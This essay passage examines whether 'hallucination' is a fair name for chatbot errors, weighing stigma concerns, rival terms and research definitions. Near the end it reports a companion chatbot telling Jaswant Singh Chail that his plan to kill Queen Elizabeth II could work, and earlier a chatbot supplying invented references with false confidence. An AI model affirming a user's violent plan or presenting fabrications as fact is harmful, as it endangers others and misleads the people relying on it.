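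### What the stigma argument needs

The AI usage can harm patients only if three things happen in turn. Readers must still hear the medical meaning in a sentence such as "the chatbot hallucinated". They must then attribute the chatbot's unreliability to people who hallucinate, and assume, for example, that someone who hears voices can't give a trustworthy account of a stomach pain. Finally, this belief has to affect how they treat people, for instance by leading a doctor to dismiss the pain or an employer to reject an applicant.

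The first step in this chain is plausible. The Cambridge Dictionary's older definition mentioned illness and drugs, and Dolcini notes that clinicians most often associate hallucinations with psychotic disorders such as schizophrenia. But a borrowed word can lose its old associations, as "virus" largely has in computing, and a teenager who first heard "hallucinate" used about chatbots may not think of psychiatry. Dictionary definitions don't show whether readers still make that association.

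The closest evidence on whether calling AI errors "hallucinations" affects attitudes to psychiatric patients is indirect. In the experiments by Inie and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, human-like descriptions of AI had little or no overall effect on trust in the products or on judgments of responsibility. Neither experiment included questions about people with a psychiatric illness. The results are a reason not to assume that a word in an article changes attitudes, but they can't show that "hallucination" has no effect on attitudes to patients.

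The psychiatrists do not supply the missing evidence. In the *JAMA Internal Medicine* letter, Thornton argued from the general principle that metaphors shape how people conceive of reality as well as describing it. None of the *Cureus* editorial's five references is a study of stigma. Two are the letters themselves, and the others are a review of AI in medicine, an article on ChatGPT's invented references and a television interview. Østergaard and Nielbo's claim is about potential stigma. The argument therefore rests on a reasonable conjecture about readers, unsupported by any measured effect on attitudes or treatment.

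Critics sometimes compare the word to journalists' use of "schizophrenic" for an indecisive government. Counting such phrases in newspapers would show how often readers encounter them, but not how they affect readers' beliefs about patients. Even an experiment showing that this use of "schizophrenic" worsens attitudes would not settle whether "hallucination" does the same. "Schizophrenic" refers to a single diagnosis, which the metaphor misdescribes as a split mind, whereas "hallucination" refers to an experience that occurs in many conditions, and the AI sense links it to falsehood. That link could be more damaging, since people who hallucinate already have reason to worry that others won't believe them, or less damaging, since the word is not the name of an illness.

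It would not be difficult to test directly whether the label increases stigma. Researchers could vary only the label on an invented reference and ask participants whom they hold responsible. They could also ask how far participants would believe a witness to a car accident who sometimes hears voices, and whether they would be willing to work with that person.

The word might also do harm without changing what the public thinks. Dolcini mentions an argument that the distress of hearing voices, particularly in schizophrenia, comes less from the voices than from how the hearer interprets them. If so, someone who constantly sees "hallucination" used to mean a machine's error might think worse of their own experience. They might also find the usage insulting, which is close to Bender's complaint that it makes light of a serious symptom. But only people who hallucinate can say whether they feel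 insulted, and neither Emsley nor Hatem and colleagues report having asked any of them.

Some writers on psychiatry see benefits in comparing model errors with human hallucinations. De Boer and colleagues, who compared Whisper's invented words with the voices patients hear, think that theories of mental illness could help engineers reduce errors, and that models could let researchers study hallucination-like errors in ways that are impossible in people. They also stress that the ability to fill in gaps supports ordinary perception, memory and imagination. Readers who learn this might find hallucinations less alien, so the comparison could conceivably reduce stigma. Neither this effect nor the feared increase in stigma has been tested.

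### Two replies

One reply is that people used the word loosely long before chatbots. Someone who misremembers a price may be told they must be hallucinating, and few would regard this as an attack on patients. The linguist Annette Gerstenberg traces the word from its origins to its figurative use in everyday language and in scholarship, according to the University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination*. But Gerstenberg (2024), in *Hallucinations in automated texts*, regards the AI usage as misleading and potentially stigmatising, and as typical of an early stage in a new field's terminology.

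The history weakens one version of the stigma argument. If people already associated hallucinating with being wrong, AI researchers did not create the association, and abandoning their usage would not remove it. But the association can still do harm, and the AI usage may strengthen it. When someone says in conversation that another person is hallucinating, both recognise the exaggeration, whereas news reports and product warnings about AI repeatedly use "hallucination" seriously, as a technical term for false statements.

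The other reply is that the word does not refer only to psychiatric illness, since many people who hallucinate have none. Dolcini notes that people in the general population report hallucinations while falling asleep or waking up. Hallucinations also occur in Parkinson's disease and in Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost some of their sight see vivid and often bizarre images.

This answer to the stigma argument is weaker than it looks, because stigma depends on what the public believes about hallucinations. If most people think that only the mentally ill see things that aren't there, the medical facts will not protect a patient from stigma. The answer also implies that the word might affect more people, including some who aren't mentally ill. For example, a woman with failing eyesight who sees small figures on the carpet may not tell her doctor, for fear of being thought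 mentally ill.

Her case also counts against the word's accuracy. She may know that the figures are not there and be able to say so. ChatGPT gave Emsley the thalamus references without any such warning, and when Emsley challenged one, it apologised and supplied another that was wrong.

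## The proposed replacements and the case for keeping the word

Critics of "hallucination" have proposed more than a dozen replacements. The doctor's invented kidney-stone reference is a convenient test of these names because the facts are clear. Most critics want a name that does not imply perception, belief or an intention to deceive, and does not borrow from psychiatry. With a useful name, the doctor would also know what went wrong.

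Psychiatrists have suggested fabrication, falsification, confabulation, misinformation, non sequitur and hasty generalization, and Mary Shaw insists on "errors". More recently, in 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin, and Nate Angell proposed "mirage" in 2025. Bender and Inie recommend "undesirable output" in a guide to talking about AI without humanising it, published in June 2026 in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

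| Term | Implies perception or belief? | Implies intent? | Borrows from psychiatry? | Identifies the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes, perception | No | Yes | No |
| Fabrication | Knowledge that the content is false | Usually | No | Yes, invented content |
| Falsification | Knowledge of the real source | Usually | No | Names a different fault, misreporting |
| Confabulation | Yes, a sincere belief | No | Yes | Partly, a gap filled with something plausible |
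| Misinformation | No | No, in most definitions | No | Only that it is false |
| Factual error | No | No | No | Only that it is false |
| Non sequitur, hasty generalization | Suggests reasoning | No | No | Name different faults, in reasoning |
| Bullshit | No | Disputed | No | Gives a cause, but covers true output too |
| Mirage | Yes, but by the user | No | No | Only that it looks real |
| Undesirable output | No | No | No | No |

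Of the proposed replacements, "factual error" has the fewest problems. But a doctor couldn't tell from the term that a whole article is imaginary, and Bender and Inie reject the very similar word "mistake".

### Why the critics' aims conflict

The word "confabulation" does not imply perception, as "hallucination" does. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, list this among the reasons for the term's popularity. They add that it is more considerate of people with mental health disorders, and that healthy people also confabulate when they retell a story. Healthy people also hallucinate, so the last reason doesn't favour either word. But Sui and colleagues also describe both terms as "anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry", and they quote a clinical definition of confabulation as a "neuropsychiatric disorder".

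The stigma objection to "hallucination" also counts against "confabulation", which is a symptom of dementia and other conditions. "Confabulation" may be less stigmatizing for now only because few people outside medicine know the word, and applying it to chatbots could make it better known. It also still suggests a mind to some extent, since a patient who confabulates believes the story. Brender objected that even saying a machine has no intention to deceive raises the question of whether it could have one.

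Sui and colleagues also want the new name because they think the behaviour has some value. They used a classifier to score how much a text resembles a story, and false or unsupported responses scored higher on average than accurate ones in all three collections of dialogue they examined. The difference was much larger in a collection of responses written by people (0.62 against 0.52) than in one of ChatGPT's responses (0.655 against 0.638), so this is only modest evidence about language models. Emsley, who thought "hallucination" too charitable, would probably object to a replacement whose advocates see the invented content as useful.

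"Fabrication" avoids implying illness but suggests intent, since a fabricated story is ordinarily a lie. People disagree about how harsh it sounds. Emsley took it from the rules on research misconduct, but Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, recommend "fact fabrication" because they think it lacks the negative connotations of "hallucination". They also recommend "stochastic parroting", meaning the repetition of patterns from the training data, and Østergaard and Nielbo's "hasty generalization". This last term would suit a chatbot that concluded from one small survey that night shifts cause kidney stones, but not the invented reference, which isn't a conclusion from anything.

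"Misinformation" implies neither illness nor intent if it means any content that contradicts the best available evidence. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) uses that working definition and treats AI hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation. One of its examples is a Google search summary that cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. That source was real but meant as a joke, whereas the doctor's source did not exist. "Misinformation" covers both errors, but someone trying to prevent them would need to know which had occurred.

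### Bullshit and mirages

Hicks, Humphries and Slater put their case to general readers in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American. They point out that Macbeth's eyesight usually works, and that it fails when he sees a dagger. A chatbot produces text that sounds human, but they argue that it never tries to represent the world, so a false sentence is not a failed attempt at a true one. They conclude that it is "bullshitting even when it says true things".

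This makes "bullshit" a poor name for errors. If the chatbot had given the doctor a genuine reference, that would have been bullshit too, so the doctor would still need a word for a reference that doesn't exist. Like Bergstrom and Ogbunu's argument, this one fits bare token prediction better than it fits chatbots that search for sources or decline to answer.

Whether "bullshit" implies intent depends on how closely one follows Frankfurt. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes him as writing that the bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but "does necessarily attempt to deceive us" about what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves such an attempt, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't and so seems to lack what Frankfurt considered necessary. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and in *Correction*,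 Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) still doubt that chatbots have intentions at all.

They also want to keep responsibility with people, and they warn that attributing agency to a program may shift blame away from its users and programmers. But "the chatbot is bullshitting" makes the program the subject, just as "the chatbot hallucinated" does, and it sounds more like an accusation against the program.

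The term "mirage" attributes the mistaken perception to the user instead of the model. A traveller with normal eyesight who sees water on a hot road is misled by a real pattern of light, just as the doctor was misled by a real pattern of text. According to The Tech Humanist Show's summary, the metaphor is meant to encourage critical thinking rather than make the technology seem almost sentient. It also has no connection with mental illness. But a mirage is a natural event for which nobody is to blame, so the term would not satisfy critics who want companies to answer for defective products.

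Mills and Angell disagree with Hicks and colleagues about whether false output needs a separate name. Angell told the podcast AI lab by information labs that a separate name saves people from "dumping all its outputs into one big undifferentiated basket". Angell also used "mirage" as a verb, in the phrase "when an AI mirages", which makes it something the machine does. The word would lose much of its advantage if that use caught on.

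Bender and Inie's "undesirable output" has none of these implications, but it also doesn't mean that the output is false. An insult, a garbled sentence and a recipe for poison are all undesirable output, and some users would include an accurate answer they didn't want to hear. The doctor would have to be told separately that the article doesn't exist. Bender and Inie could reply that "the system output a reference to an article that does not exist" is accurate and needs no special noun. That description works well for one incident, but it is less convenient for a researcher who is counting thousands of them and needs a short label.

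### Does any mental metaphor work?

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that the search for a better metaphor is the problem. They use a theory from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, in which a metaphor applies ideas about a familiar subject to a less familiar one. "I'm a little rusty today", for example, applies what people know about machines to the mind. A metaphor can fail because the two subjects are too different, because their parts don't correspond, or because the supposedly familiar subject is unclear.

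They think "hallucination" fails in all of these ways. Chatbots have no conscious experiences, and specialists disagree about what hallucinations are. Their most specific objection is that hallucinations occur in perception, whereas producing language is an action. The invented reference fits this objection because the chatbot read the doctor's question correctly and went wrong when writing the answer.

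Pantsar and Fabry reject "confabulation" partly because confabulating patients typically seem to remember events from their own past, and a chatbot has no personal past. They reject "bullshit" because even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda. Hicks and colleagues argued that ChatGPT could count as a hard bullshitter if its design gives it the function of deceiving readers about what they are reading. Pantsar and Fabry answer that describing a program as if it had intentions does not give it any, and that the developers' intentions are a separate matter from the program's errors.

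Pantsar and Fabry's demand that a metaphor have a clear source is too strict. Psychologists also disagree about memory and attention, yet few people are confused by "computer memory". Pantsar and Fabry reply to a similar objection by citing evidence that ordinary people differ over words such as "pain" and "lying", but people still use those words successfully. A metaphor needs only enough shared meaning to make its point, and Ji and colleagues wanted to convey that the output seems real.

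Pantsar and Fabry have a better argument when they ask what the metaphors add to plain descriptions such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". For a single false statement, the metaphors often add very little. But people also disagree about which plain word to use. Pantsar and Fabry consider "error" misleading for software designed to be right only most of the time, and suggest that "issue" may be more accurate. Shaw wanted "errors" because softer words make a defect sound minor, which is why a company's press office would probably prefer "issue".

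Some philosophers accept the use of metaphor but disagree about which one is best. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the University of Exeter philosopher Lucy Osler cites Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who point out that critics who recommend "bullshit" still describe AI in human terms. Gunkel and Coghlan find "hallucination" and "confabulation" more apt. Osler suspects that several metaphors are useful because each highlights something different.

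### What researchers call it

Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 records that defined AI hallucination, some by relying on a definition in another paper. They found no consistent definition and little agreement on what characterizes a hallucination. Even within machine translation, one group described hallucinated text as "fluent but irrelevant" and another as "fluent but inadequate". In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues later found substantial variation in terms and definitions across 64 studies in which people evaluated hallucinations.

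Another review, by Venkit and colleagues in 2024, audited 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review also found that definitions had drifted, and that researchers define the term differently from the way affected users experience the problem. The survey is apparently the source of the often repeated figure that 40.46% of researchers prefer "fabrication". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) repeats it without giving the question or the number of respondents. The figure can't be a percentage of all 171 practitioners, since 69 of them would be 40.35% and 70 would be 40.94%. Without the question and the total, it is weak evidence of what the field wants, and it is less than a majority in any case.

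Official bodies have not settled on a word either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose "confabulation" for its 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI, and mentioned "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names. According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices discusses how erroneous output makes devices less reliable without explicitly mentioning hallucination.

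### Reasons to keep "hallucination"

The simplest reason to keep "hallucination" is that people know what it refers to. When Maleki and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "AI hallucination" in 2023, they got 17,000 results, too many to review. A doctor who wants to know why a chatbot invented a reference will find far more under this word than under "mirage". Searching for "fabrication" would also bring up research fraud and the manufacture of computer chips, and searching for "error" would return too many unrelated results to be useful. Even opponents of describing AI in human terms use the word. EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, which urges people to stop talking about generative AI as if it were human, calls hallucinations an inevitable result of how language models work.

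The word "hallucination" is also brief, and it conveys that the output is convincing, which "factual error" does not. Müller and colleagues found some indication that this matters to users. They asked 193 people to try to provoke hallucinations in chatbots and then rate the answers on several scales from −1 to +1. Participants rated the presentation of the answers worse than their accuracy, giving an average of 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for ease of checking sources, and 0.09 for absence of deceptive presentation. However, these are impressions from sessions designed to produce bad answers, and nobody checked which answers were false.

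Müller and colleagues accept that the critics raise substantive objections, but point out that users will meet confident falsehoods whatever people call them. This is a good reason not to let the dispute hold up research, but it doesn't support keeping the word "hallucination", since researchers could measure the same falsehoods under another name.

Researchers can keep the word despite the lack of an agreed definition, because they can supply one. For medical scans, Xia and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for realistic abnormalities that the software has added, such as a false lesion. They call the removal of a real lesion an illusion, and a wildly implausible addition, such as an extra organ, a delusion. These distinctions are useful to a radiologist, though they take even more vocabulary from psychiatry.

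In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published the most detailed scheme for language models. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty the model expresses, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues considered the alternatives and kept "hallucination" as the general term for a confident wrong answer, with two subtypes.

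To tell the subtypes apart, they ask the model the same question again, varying the wording, the instructions and the settings for how the software picks tokens, without adding any hints. If any version produces the correct answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a psychological experiment in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", though they know that it was Noah's ark. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation". If no version is correct but at least one makes the model express uncertainty, they do not count the case as a hallucination.

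The distinction has practical value. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods, those meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which probably require new information or retraining. Methods meant to detect hallucinations flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. A single hallucination rate would have hidden both results. About ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels, although a further rewording could always produce the right answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion.

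The scheme labels a question rather than an individual answer, which is awkward for the invented reference. Suppose none of the chatbot's answers cites a real article, but one rewording of the question produces an answer that expresses uncertainty. The question is then classed as uncertainty, even though the doctor asked it in the original words and received a confident reference to an article that doesn't exist.

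The scheme also does not settle what "confabulation" means. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, used the word in 2024 for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names the right target for sotorasib on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues would call that wrong answer a semantic illusion, because the model can also give the right one. They would call a misconception that the model repeats every time a confabulation, which Farquhar and colleagues would not. The definitions differ even though Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford is an author of both papers. Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" would therefore introduce a new ambiguity.

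This is a strong case for keeping the term in research, provided that each paper defines it. The case is weaker for public use, because a patient who reads that a chatbot "hallucinated" will not see the definition, and a precise definition does not reduce stigma.

### Hallucinating with a chatbot

Osler proposes a different use for the word, in which people hallucinate with AI. The idea depends on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain to tools and other people. In the standard example, a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook that he always carries, so the notebook works as part of his memory. If an entry is wrong, Otto misremembers. Osler argues that a chatbot that someone constantly relies on can play the same role, and that the resulting false memory or belief belongs to the person and the software together.

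The doctor's reference could become such a case if the doctor doesn't check the DOI, saves the chatbot's summary and consults it for months. The doctor may come to remember a study that linked night shifts to kidney stones, and the chatbot may confirm the memory whenever the subject comes up. The software's error would then be part of how the doctor thinks about kidney stones.

A chatbot can also support a false belief that began with the user. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot told him that he was well trained and that the plan could work, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler acknowledges that most of the examples look more like delusional thinking than hallucination, and uses both terms broadly to cover clinical and non-clinical cases. Osler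 uses "hallucination" partly because it is already common in popular discussions of AI.

This use answers the objection about perception, since one member of the pair is a person with senses and beliefs. It does not help with stigma, because it extends a clinical word to ordinary users with mistaken memories, and its most vivid example is a man with a psychiatric diagnosis who set out to commit murder. Critics concerned with accountability might also object, because the chatbot's maker can more easily disown an error that belongs jointly to the doctor and the chatbot.
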